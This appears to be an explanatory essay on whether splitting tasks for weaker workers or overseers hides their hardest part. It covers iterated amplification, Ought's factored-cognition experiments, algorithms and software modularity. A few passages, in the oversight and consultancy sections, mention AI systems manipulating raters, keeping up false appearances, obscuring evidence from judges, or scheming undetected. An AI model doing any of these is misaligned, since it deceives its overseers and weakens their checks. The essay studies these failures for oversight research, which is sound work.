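# Does Decomposing a Task Quietly Discard Its Hardest Part?

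## Why tasks are split for weaker workers and overseers

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. Companies do this all the time. One team designs a car's battery, another designs its steering, and few of the people involved could build the whole car. Since the late 2010s, some AI safety researchers have wanted to split hard questions, long arguments and large programs into pieces small enough for a weaker worker to solve or a weaker overseer to check. A worker solves one subtask and usually sees only that subtask. An overseer judges whether work is correct or safe, often with less skill or time than whoever did it. The decomposer is the person, program or model that chooses the split, and much of the dispute over these plans is about how much of the hard thinking the decomposer has done before the workers start.

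### The oversight problem

Most people have had to judge work they could not have done themselves, such as a roof repair or a diagnosis. They ask a second expert they trust, have the first one explain the reasoning, or wait to see whether the roof leaks. The oversight problem arises when none of these methods is good enough.

Training a machine learning system requires some way to judge each attempt. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that judgment can come from. In a game of Go, it comes from the rules. For driving "well", a person can watch and judge. Designing a transit system belongs to a class the paper calls "beyond human scale", because no single person can do the job or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait to see how the city fares, but they would need ten years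 to learn from each attempt. Instead, they often train on something measurable that tends to correlate with quality, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system trained hard enough on such a measure may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. In a standard definition, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their overseers at most of the skills a task requires. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it more plainly as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

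Overseers are short of time as well as skill, and the lack of time may become a problem first. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of code could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

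Splitting a task seems to address both shortages. An overseer who cannot judge a change of ten thousand lines might manage a piece of fifty, and two hundred overseers could review all the pieces in an afternoon. Whether this works depends on how hard the pieces are to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) says that splitting is useful as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than they can judge the main task. The paper, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns judgements in AI safety research, such as what an experiment on one model implies about its successor. These tasks have no clear criteria of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. The researchers consider it an open question whether the condition holds for such tasks.

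*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, but adds that empirical validation of the best-known oversight schemes is still limited. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a scheme in production.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

The best-known plan built on splitting tasks is Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. Suppose a planner has to say which of two transit system designs is better but can't tell by looking. She gives each copy of a model one subquestion, such as which design serves more people, which costs less, or what could go wrong with each. She then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, such as how much risk is acceptable, and gives a verdict. Christiano and colleagues call the model X, the human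 H, and the two working together Amplify^H(X), which is slower than X alone but somewhat better. They train X on many questions and verdicts from the joint system until X can give such verdicts without the intermediate steps. The planner can then give one copy the whole cost comparison, which she previously had to break up further, so her next verdicts improve too, and X is trained on those. At the very start, X answers at random, so the planner ignores it and X learns only the simple answers she can give unaided. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the planner.

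The team only has to do slightly better than a single copy. If ten copies together do ten percent better than one, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work. But the plan does require a person who can find helpful subquestions and combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this "strictly easier" than solving the task without the model's help. In one sense that is hard to deny, since anyone who could solve the task alone could also direct the helpers or ignore them. However, the claim doesn't specify how much easier it is, and for a task beyond human scale, splitting might be much easier than solving and still be too hard for a person. Their experiments, on five small algorithmic puzzles, used a hand-coded split, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting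 real-world tasks.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of the plan, explains that the plan depends on two assumptions about human ability. The first is that there is some threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time, memory and equally able assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. The second is that at least some human experts are above that threshold. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence on assumptions of this kind.

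Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project page for its research programme of that name, describes an attempt to solve difficult problems by combining many small pieces of work, each "mostly context-free", from contributors who never see the whole. Its example is a person who has fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question. Someone who has never heard of supersymmetry could not answer a question about broken supersymmetry in that time. If that person had 100 fast copies of themselves, each with its own fifteen minutes, and each copy had 100 more, the 10,100 helpers would have about 2,500 hours of thinking time between them, more than a year of full-time work. But none of them would have thought about anything for longer than fifteen minutes. If a human student needs months to absorb the physics, the helpers have to replace those months with written questions and answers, and somebody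 has to know which questions to write.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained subtasks that are easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone who has never seen the original task can solve it. Unlike members of an ordinary project team, who know what they are building, a person working on part of a hard physics problem need not even know that it concerns physics. Workers also have a strict time limit. In Relay, a 2018 experiment in which programmers handed mathematical puzzles from one to the next, each programmer had ten minutes, and reading a complex problem could take all of that time.

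Ought set these limits because it wanted to train models to imitate human deliberation, and an experimenter can record what a person does in a short, isolated piece of thinking far more fully than a month of someone's thinking. Small steps also give an overseer something to inspect. The project's tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only final results.

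### Five steps and one bug report

A decomposed task has five steps. Someone locates the part of the object that matters, someone splits the work, workers solve the subtasks, someone checks the results, and someone recombines them into one answer. Every step has to happen, though a large task may repeat the steps several times and one person may do several of them without noticing.

Suppose a subscription service runs on a program of 400,000 lines, and a customer in Lisbon complains that it charged her twice for one renewal on the last Sunday of October. The double charge appears in the payment records, but the payment code worked correctly. The fault is in the scheduler, which stores renewal times as local clock times. The clocks went back that night, so 1:30 a.m. occurred twice and the scheduler triggered her renewal both times. Tracing the double charge to this fault is called localization,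 and it might take an experienced engineer most of a day.

She then splits the repair into three subtasks: making the function that computes the next renewal use universal time, converting the renewal times already in the database, and making the payment function refuse a second charge for the same renewal. Three junior colleagues who have never heard of the customer can take one each, and the first may need only ten minutes. A reviewer checks each change against its description and finds nothing wrong. But the changes must still be recombined, and if the new function goes live before the conversion has run, it will read old local times as universal ones. Renewals in most other countries will then happen at the wrong hour, even though each change was correct.

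The junior colleagues can repair a program of 400,000 lines in ten minutes with no context once somebody has narrowed it to one function and said what is wrong there. Someone who watched only the junior colleagues would miss that earlier work and overestimate what they can do alone. Experimenters often build this narrowing into a test by telling the worker where to look. Such a test has a given location, which researchers also call "oracle" or "perfect" localization. This is a reasonable way to measure the third step on its own, but it can be a badly inaccurate measure of the whole task. Suppose weak workers correct 95 percent of faults when someone points to the right function, but find that function for only 20 percent of bug reports. Starting from the reports, they would fix about 19 percent of the faults.

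So a demonstration that weak workers can handle the pieces shows little about the whole task if a stronger party did the locating and splitting. For each proposed use of decomposition, we need to know who did those two steps, what they knew, and whether someone equally able will be present when the method is used. Using a strong decomposer can still be worthwhile. If the firm employs the engineer anyway, and one day of her time saves a month of other people's, the split saves labour. But it does not show that a team of junior colleagues could have managed without her. The hopes for iterated amplification depend on something close to that, because the human at the top is meant to end up directing work that no human could do.

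### Solving a task and overseeing one

Tasks are sometimes split so that weak workers can solve them, and sometimes so that a weak overseer can check what a strong worker has already done. Evidence about whether splitting achieves the first aim does not show whether it achieves the second without further argument.

Suppose a capable model has found the fault behind the double charge and written the three changes, and a junior programmer has to decide whether to accept them. She may have been unable to find the fault herself, but she can set a test machine's clock to that Sunday, watch the renewal run twice, apply the changes and watch it run once. People who can't solve a problem themselves can therefore still be useful as overseers, because the stronger worker locates the fault and the overseer only has to confirm it.

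That also makes her dependent on what the worker shows her. If the program that sends reminder emails also uses local time and the model doesn't mention it, she can verify every claim and still approve an incomplete repair. The same problem appeared in experiments on consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer before a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites trials with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, a second model argues for the opposing answer. Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy in experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. One interpretation is that debate gives part of the search to an opponent who has a reason to find what the first speaker left out.

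A worker's errors can escape an overseer even if the worker doesn't intend to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also think existing schemes treat combining the results of subtasks as simpler than it is. They imagine ten research papers by an AI system, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. An overseer could judge all ten papers correctly and still be wrong about the model if the papers share an assumption. Suppose each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion if those chances are independent, but one in ten if the whole risk lies in the shared assumption.

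An experimenter needs to know the right answer to tell whether an overseer has judged well, but for work that nobody can judge, no one can supply that answer. Anthropic proposes using tasks on which human specialists succeed while unaided non-specialists and current models fail, so that the specialists can say afterwards who was right. In Anthropic's first trial of this design, participants answered exam questions and questions about long texts under a time limit, with help from an unreliable chat assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided. They used ordinary conversation, which Anthropic describes as a trivial baseline, and had no formal scheme for splitting the task. An experiment on decomposition therefore needs to compare it with ordinary conversation as well as with no help.

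## Where the difficulty goes when a task is split

The total work in a decomposed task is the work of splitting it, solving all the pieces, and recombining the answers. In the double-charge example, the total includes the engineer's day of searching as well as her colleagues' minutes. Computer scientists have long calculated this total for sorting and arithmetic, where they can count every step.

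### Sorting and multiplication

A divide-and-conquer algorithm splits a problem into smaller copies of itself, solves each copy in the same way, and joins the answers. Its cost follows a recurrence, a formula that gives the cost of a large problem in terms of the cost of smaller ones:

T(n) = aT(n/b) + f(n)

Here *T*(*n*) is the number of steps the algorithm needs for an input of size *n*. The algorithm splits the problem into *a* pieces, each 1/*b* the size of the original, so solving all the pieces takes *aT*(*n*/*b*) steps. The last term, *f*(*n*), is the number of steps needed to split the problem and join the answers. The algorithm keeps splitting each piece until the pieces are small enough to solve directly.

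Since f(n) covers both splitting and joining, two algorithms can have the same recurrence even if one works mainly in the split and the other mainly in the join. Merge sort cuts a list in the middle without examining the items, sorts each half, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. In his lecture notes *Recursion*, Jeff Erickson calls the cut "completely trivial" and says all the real work happens in the merge. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side. Everything on the left belongs before everything on the right, so joining the sides takes no work.

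Merge sort takes about 20 million steps to sort a million items, because its running time grows in proportion to n log n. Quicksort does about as well if its pivots land near the middle. But if a programmer always uses the last item as the pivot and the list is already in order, each split separates only the pivot from the rest, and the total rises to about half a trillion comparisons. Finding the median first would guarantee a good pivot, but Erickson's upper bound for that is 16 comparisons per item, while the partition itself takes only about one, so most programmers make a quick guess instead.

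*Divide and Conquer Sorts*, another set of lecture notes, gives the general rule that the work must happen in the division, the merge or both. But a better split can also reduce the total work. To multiply 31 by 42, we can cut each number into its digits and compute four small products: 3 × 4, 3 × 2, 1 × 4 and 1 × 2. We can cut longer numbers in half the same way, which gives four multiplications of numbers half as long. This split doesn't reduce the work, because its recurrence, with a = 4 and b = 2, gives a number of steps proportional to n², the same as ordinary long multiplication.

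In 1956 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than on the order of n² steps, and he repeated the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in 1960. About a week later Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, showed him a faster method. In 31 × 42, for example, the two middle products are needed only as a sum, 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Once the outer products, 12 and 2, are known, one more multiplication gives that sum, since 12 + 2 − (3 − 1)(4 − 2) = 10. The method therefore needs three multiplications instead of four. For numbers of 1,024 digits, which the method halves ten times, the count of single-digit products falls from about 1,050,000 to 59,049.

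The recurrence counts the steps of Karatsuba's method each time it runs, but leaves out the work of discovering the method. That omission is harmless for multiplication, because Karatsuba made the discovery once and everyone since has reused it. But each bug report or research question may need a new split, so whoever supplies the split has to do that thinking again for every task, and a full account of the work has to include it.

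### Factoring 8051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school mathematics contest from around 1960 that asked him to factor 8051 in five minutes without a calculator. He was sure he had time to try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, but he suspected there was a shortcut and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He started dividing too late and missed the problem.

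The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97. Checking this takes one multiplication, but finding the factors by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 23 divisions.

A teacher could split this task among 24 children by giving each one of the 24 primes below 90 and asking whether it divides 8051. This works, and the teacher doesn't need to know the answer. Together the children do about as much division as one child would alone, but they finish sooner. A teacher who already knows the answer could instead give a single child the number 83. That child will also succeed, but all we learn is that the child can divide by 83.

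The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Pomerance mentions a 129-digit challenge number that was not factored until 1994. To give each child one prime to test, the teacher would need a number of children more than sixty digits long. The child who received the right divisor would still have only one division to do, though a long one.

The shortcut in the contest was to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Pierre de Fermat's factoring method turns this into a procedure that subtracts the number from each square above it in turn until the difference is itself a square. For 8051 the first attempt works. The hard part for a contestant was having the idea, and a hint such as "compare it with 8100" leaves hardly anything to do. Counting the arithmetic steps before and after the hint would not measure how much the hint helped. Loop invariants in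 program verification, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop, can be hints of the same kind.

Fermat's method is also fast only for some numbers. It works quickly on 8051 because both factors are close to the square root, and Pomerance points out that only a small fraction of numbers have such a factor. For another number in his article, 2041 = 13 × 157, trial division finds 13 at the sixth prime, while Fermat's method goes through 40 squares. Someone splitting up the task who knows both methods still has to guess which one to use.

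Factoring looks encouraging for oversight, since an overseer who could never have found 83 can confirm it in a minute. The check is quick because the worker has reported a specific factor to test. If the worker instead reports that 8051 has no prime factor below 80, the obvious way to check is to repeat all 22 divisions. Someone who has to approve a security audit that found no flaws is in a similar position, since she may have to repeat the whole search to confirm it.

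### The parity of many bits

Some properties of a whole don't show up in any of its parts. One example is the parity of a string of random bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who has read 999 bits out of 1,000 knows no more about the parity than someone who has read none, because the last bit is equally likely to change it or leave it the same.

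If the question is instead whether most of the bits are 1s, each bit gives slight evidence about the answer, and someone who has read 999 of them almost always knows it. An overseer can therefore learn about a majority from a sample of the bits, but she can't learn anything about parity this way.

Yet parity is easy to compute in pieces. A hundred workers can take ten bits each and report "odd" or "even", and the parity of their reports is the parity of the whole. The difficulty is that any odd number of wrong reports reverses the final answer. If each worker is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the final answer is right only about 57 percent of the time, even though each worker would do very well if tested alone.

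Many practical questions depend on how the parts combine, though few do so as completely as parity. When the double charge was repaired, each change was correct, and only the order in which they went live could do harm. To see that, a reviewer has to consider two changes together. Three changes form only three pairs, but 200 form 19,900, and some faults depend on more than two changes.

### Choosing where to cut

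Programmers were dividing large programs into parts long before anyone proposed dividing work among language models. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compares two ways of dividing the same small program into modules, which are parts that different people can write. The program makes an index by producing every rotation of each line of text and printing all the rotations in alphabetical order. The rotations of "cost of splitting" are the line itself, "of splitting cost" and "splitting cost of".

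Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each step a module, with one each to read, rotate, alphabetize, and print the lines, and a small one to control the rest. His alternative starts from the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hides each one inside a single module. For example, only one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character in a particular word.

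Both versions work, and after assembly they could even be the same program, but they differ in how hard they are to write and change. If the lines no longer fit in memory, programmers using the flowchart split must change every module, because every module reads the stored lines directly, while those using the alternative change only one. The flowchart split is the one that comes to mind first, but it leaves the teams a lot of joint work. They must agree on detailed table formats before they can work separately, and Parnas expected designing those formats to be a major part of the job. Under the alternative, they have to agree on little more than the names and inputs of some functions.

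Parnas also found, in hindsight, a mistake in his own division. His specification for the rotating module fixed the order of the rotations, which no other module needed to know, and this ruled out some sensible designs. His evidence is limited to one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and a judgement, which he calls subjective, about which version is easier to understand. He also concedes that a program divided his way will usually run more slowly unless programmers take special measures. But the example still shows that two splits of one task, with modules of similar size, can leave very different amounts of work for the people who fit the pieces together.

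Ten years earlier, the social scientist Herbert Simon had asked why some systems are easy to divide into parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the whole building. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently, and over long periods the other parts affect it only through their overall state.

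Two people studying this building should divide it along the thick walls. If each took half of every room, their pieces would be the same size, but neither could predict anything without constantly asking the other. Mathematically, "vanishingly few" of all the systems we could imagine divide so conveniently. Simon argued that such systems are nevertheless common in nature, because complex things arise much faster when they can form from stable smaller parts. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other loses his shop because his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he stops to answer the phone.

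This is the best general reason to expect decomposition to work on many real tasks. But Simon saw a weakness in it. If some important systems are complex but lack such structure, we may fail to notice or understand them, so the systems we know well may be a misleading sample. He thought his evolutionary argument was at least half the truth and left the rest open. There is a further doubt about tasks, because people tend to hand over in pieces the ones they already know how to divide.

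Another of Simon's examples shows what makes the pieces easy. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set one dial at a time and needs about 500. Dividing the safe into dials helps only because the clicks let the burglar confirm each dial before the others are right. Without them, the safe would stay shut whether nine dials were correct or none. An experimenter who tells workers which part of a program contains the fault is giving them the same kind of information, so the result will carry over to real use only if something there also provides it.

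### A test with three conditions

When the pieces of a task turn out to be easy, the difficulty may have disappeared, moved to another step, or gone unmeasured. Karatsuba's method removes some of it by requiring fewer multiplications. Quicksort moves the work of merge sort's joining step into the splitting step. The teacher who gives a child the number 83 leaves the work of finding that number unmeasured. Someone who sees only that the workers succeed can't tell these cases apart.

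An experimenter can separate them by running the same tasks under three conditions. In the whole condition, workers receive the complete task and nothing else. In the given-location condition, they are also told where to look. In the given-split condition, they receive ready-made subtasks, and the experimenter joins their answers and scores the result. Each condition should use different workers of similar ability, because someone who has already seen a fault can't look for it afresh. Total working time should also be equal, so three people with ten minutes each should be compared with one person with thirty.

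Suppose junior programmers repair 20 of 100 faults from the bug reports alone, 70 when they also know which function is faulty, and 90 when they receive written subtasks that name the function and describe each change. Then knowing the location adds 50 repairs, and having someone divide and describe the work adds another 20. The remaining ten failures come from the subtasks themselves or from combining them.

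The next step is to find out how much work it took to produce the locations and the subtasks. If a simple program produced them from the bug reports in a second, the split has removed most of the difficulty. If an engineer spent a day on each, the difficulty has moved to her, which may still be worthwhile. If the experimenter copied them from the known repairs, nobody has yet measured the hard part. The work of splitting matters even when a model does it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that existing ways of splitting tasks with language models face a trade-off between performance and cost.

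Workers who are given a location also learn that there is something to find, so their results may not show how often they would raise false alarms over sound code. Including some locations where nothing is wrong corrects for this.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this test. Users of a 3D scene editor describe a change in ordinary words, and the system has to identify the objects, operation, and values they mean. Gowda ran 88 test cases on nine language models, from one with 494 million parameters to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model did everything in one version, while in the other a conventional program identified the objects and the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and the model filled in the rest.

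| Share correct | Smallest model, whole task | Smallest model, with help | Fable, whole task | Fable, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The gap between the two models shrank from 62 percentage points to five. The helping program worked from the user's request, without access to the correct answers, and would also be available in normal use, so this is a better result than one that depends on an experimenter's knowledge. But the program can look up an object only if someone has already named it, and Gowda acknowledges that needing these labels is the method's real drawback. The model still had to name any unlabeled object, and the strongest models kept their advantage there, though the test had only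 nine such cases.

The table also shows that a split that helps a weak model can make a strong one less accurate. Fable chose the right operation every time when it did the whole task, but only 86 percent of the time with help, because the helping program made most of those choices and its mistakes carried over to every model.

Gowda's two versions cannot show how much of the gain came from being given the right objects, because the helping program supplied the objects and the operation together. In 51 of the 88 cases, the smallest model's attempt at the whole task contained no readable command, so some of its improvement may have come from no longer having to write a complete command. A version that supplied only the objects would have helped to separate these effects.

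The result of splitting a task can depend on who or what chooses the split. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied models that write short programs from examples. One task is to turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4, which a program can do by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. One model, the decomposer, proposes what the list should look like after the next step, and a second model, the solver, writes the code for that step.

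Zenkner and colleagues trained one decomposer to imitate the steps of known solutions. They trained another on the same steps but also rewarded it when its proposals made the correct code easier for the solver to write. The imitator reproduced the known steps more often, but the solver wrote correct code less often from its proposals. Even when given the known steps, the solver failed on some tasks that it solved with the second decomposer's help, and fewer than 2 percent of those solutions matched the known program. A low score with one split may therefore mean that the split suited its writer better than the worker who had to use it, so an experimenter should try more than one split.

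The better decomposer still relied heavily on known solutions. Its reward depended on the correct program. When the researchers stopped showing it the known steps and kept only the reward, the system solved fewer than 20 percent of the test tasks in a single trial. A task that nobody has solved would have no such program to train on.

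## What happened when people had to split problems themselves

In Ought's Relay experiment, volunteers had to split the problems themselves. Each had ten minutes to make progress on a problem they had never seen, and then left the rest to a stranger.

### Relay

Relay ran from September to November 2018 and used puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems take some mathematical insight and a short computer program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a window for code. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code, and the chain continued until someone computed the answer the website accepts. Players could read everything their predecessors had left, so the rules were looser than in factored cognition proper. Ought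 wanted to see how people would divide the work if left to themselves.

The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Four of the chains show how much the results varied.

| Puzzle | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
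| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by one hundred-millionth |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

Four solved out of 40 is a less bad result than it sounds, because the puzzles got little time. The 48 hours come to 72 minutes per puzzle on average, and Ought counted only 25 puzzles with at least five turns. The other 15 had at most 40 minutes each, which may not have been enough for one person working alone either, so the longer chains are better evidence.

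The longest chain worked on a puzzle that asks how many numbers of up to 40 digits contain all ten digits and have neighboring digits that differ by exactly one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line marked the number's first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress on everything else, but the faulty line was still there when the 41st player finished.

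A small test can expose a bug like this. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that omits the 9 will find none. But a player who ran that test would still have had to find the faulty line, which required understanding both the puzzle and the code. Each new player had to start from scratch. If reading takes eight of each player's ten minutes, 41 players have 82 minutes left for the work, in two-minute pieces.

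One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a definite next step. In a puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. The player could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. An earlier player had already worked out that the solution needed such a test, and working that out is a large part of solving the puzzle.

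Ought found it helpful when players spent part of a turn restating the problem more simply for the next person, wrote tests for finished parts, or kept a list that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that were still too vague. Players usually needed several attempts before they focused on helping the next player instead of getting as far as possible themselves, and most played only a few times.

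Ought concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. The players might have improved with practice, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Some of the volunteers could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so it is hard to say which failures came from splitting the work.

### From splitting tasks to splitting judgements

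Ought tested a stricter arrangement with a web app called Mosaic. Each participant received one question and could pass subquestions to other people, but saw nothing else of the resulting tree. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Ought reports that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split among several people, so the groups finished only a few.

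Most sessions allowed about 90 seconds for each piece of work, and Ought came to think this made the task unnecessarily hard. It planned to replace the time limit with a limit on how much people could read and write, such as 400 characters. It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the central difficulty of the problem.

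To keep the trees small, Ought gave some participants, called oracles, full background information and no time limit. An oracle directly answers any subquestion that people could clearly answer by splitting it further, and everyone else works on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of time, but somebody has to decide in advance which subquestions people could clearly answer. If that person is wrong, the oracle does the hard part and the experiment doesn't test whether people could have done it by splitting.

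In March 2019 Ought switched from what it calls factored generation, where participants split up a task in order to do it, to factored evaluation, where they split up the job of judging someone else's answer. For example, a participant might have to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about the nouns in a sentence, instead of listing all the nouns.

Ought gave several reasons for favouring factored evaluation. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in laboriously reproducing those answers from small pieces. Judging an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. Factored evaluation suits the training of AI systems better too, because when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, training it requires some measure of which of its attempts are better, and judgements provide that measure. The last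 reason came from the experiments, in which any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. Ought could have used experts' answers in place of most of the tree and had an adversary choose which branches to examine, but that would have been close to factored evaluation.

Ought changed course because it had found that splitting tasks was very expensive and had independent reasons to prefer judging, not because it had shown that people can't split them.

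The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork*. A judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to deceive the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who decided in the same way which reply was honest.

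These trees also grew. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought considered giving each subtask to several people and taking a vote, which would multiply the work again. To make the trees much smaller, so that people could finish them, Ought asked the two experts to agree on one branch to explore and to accept each other's answers everywhere else. The experts then have to find the point their dispute depends on.

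Ought had expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as more people tried to win, but they didn't. Many of the participants' tactics suited only album reviews and the rules of the game, and Ought's employees also struggled to invent good strategies. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate fully on strategies. From then on, its employees would design the splits and the participants would carry them out. In 2020, Ought followed this with a study of whether people can judge an argument one step at a time.

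### Crowd workers who plan their own work

Researchers who hire large numbers of people online for small paid jobs ran into the same difficulty earlier. They call the plan for dividing a job among these workers a workflow, and one person usually designs it. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), an analysis of 107 papers, describes the objectives a designer can choose, such as creative output, and the tactics for achieving them.

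In 2012 Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann tried having workers plan the work themselves. Their system, Turkomatic, asked a worker either to do a job or, if it was too big, to divide it into smaller jobs for others. The requester, who had ordered the work, could watch the plan develop and change it. In two evaluations, the workers' plans were only partly successful without supervision, and the results improved substantially when the requester stepped in. The requester knew what the finished work was for, which is hard to tell from one small part of it.

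Plans written in advance can save a lot of time. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes a system in which a user lays out a sequence of tasks for hired experts and a computer manages the handoffs between them. The teams made design prototypes, courses and animated films in half the work time of traditional self-managed teams. This is a better result than any in Relay, and the experts achieved it by following a split that somebody had prepared for them.

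Splitting a task in advance causes trouble when the work turns out differently than planned. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six online teams that were building web applications. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept workers from changing the plan when they needed to. Retelny and colleagues suggest that this may be a basic limit on fixed workflows, since complex work always needs some replanning. If they are right, no one can finish splitting a complex task before the workers start. Someone who understands the whole task has to stay available, or the workers have to understand enough of it to replan.

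Engineers who design hardware in teams also say that the easiest solution may lie outside the part where the problem appears. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by finding out that the customer never needed the feature. Ten engineers who constantly explain their work to one another can notice such solutions, but a hundred with a tenth of the time each probably can't.

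### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the outcome of Relay was easy to predict. He offered the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions.

Wentworth starts from the tree of helpers that iterated amplification approximates, which he compares to an endless bureaucracy. The helpers are people, or models trained to imitate people, so he expects them to fail in the same ways as people in large organizations.

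Supporters can answer that real officials compete for power, while these helpers would all want to solve the problem. But Wentworth thinks most officials already mean well. He thinks their organizations are short of coordination and good interfaces, meaning ways for people to tell each other what they need and to recognize whether the result is good. In one of his examples, a business owner asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both want a good contract, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better one. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, and he sees no good general solution.

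Persuasive mistakes can also spread when the helpers mean well. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores the question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing enough, each helper above will pass it on, whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the ones that reach the top will tend to be the most convincing.

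Wentworth accepts that many tasks split well, as assembly lines show, but he criticizes the hope of solving AI alignment mainly by splitting it up. A single subproblem that people can't divide without missing something important could spoil the whole result. If a project has 200 subproblems and each has a 99 percent chance of dividing well, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 13 percent. A manager would normally give an awkward subproblem to one expert for six months, but can't do so if every worker is restricted to short, isolated pieces.

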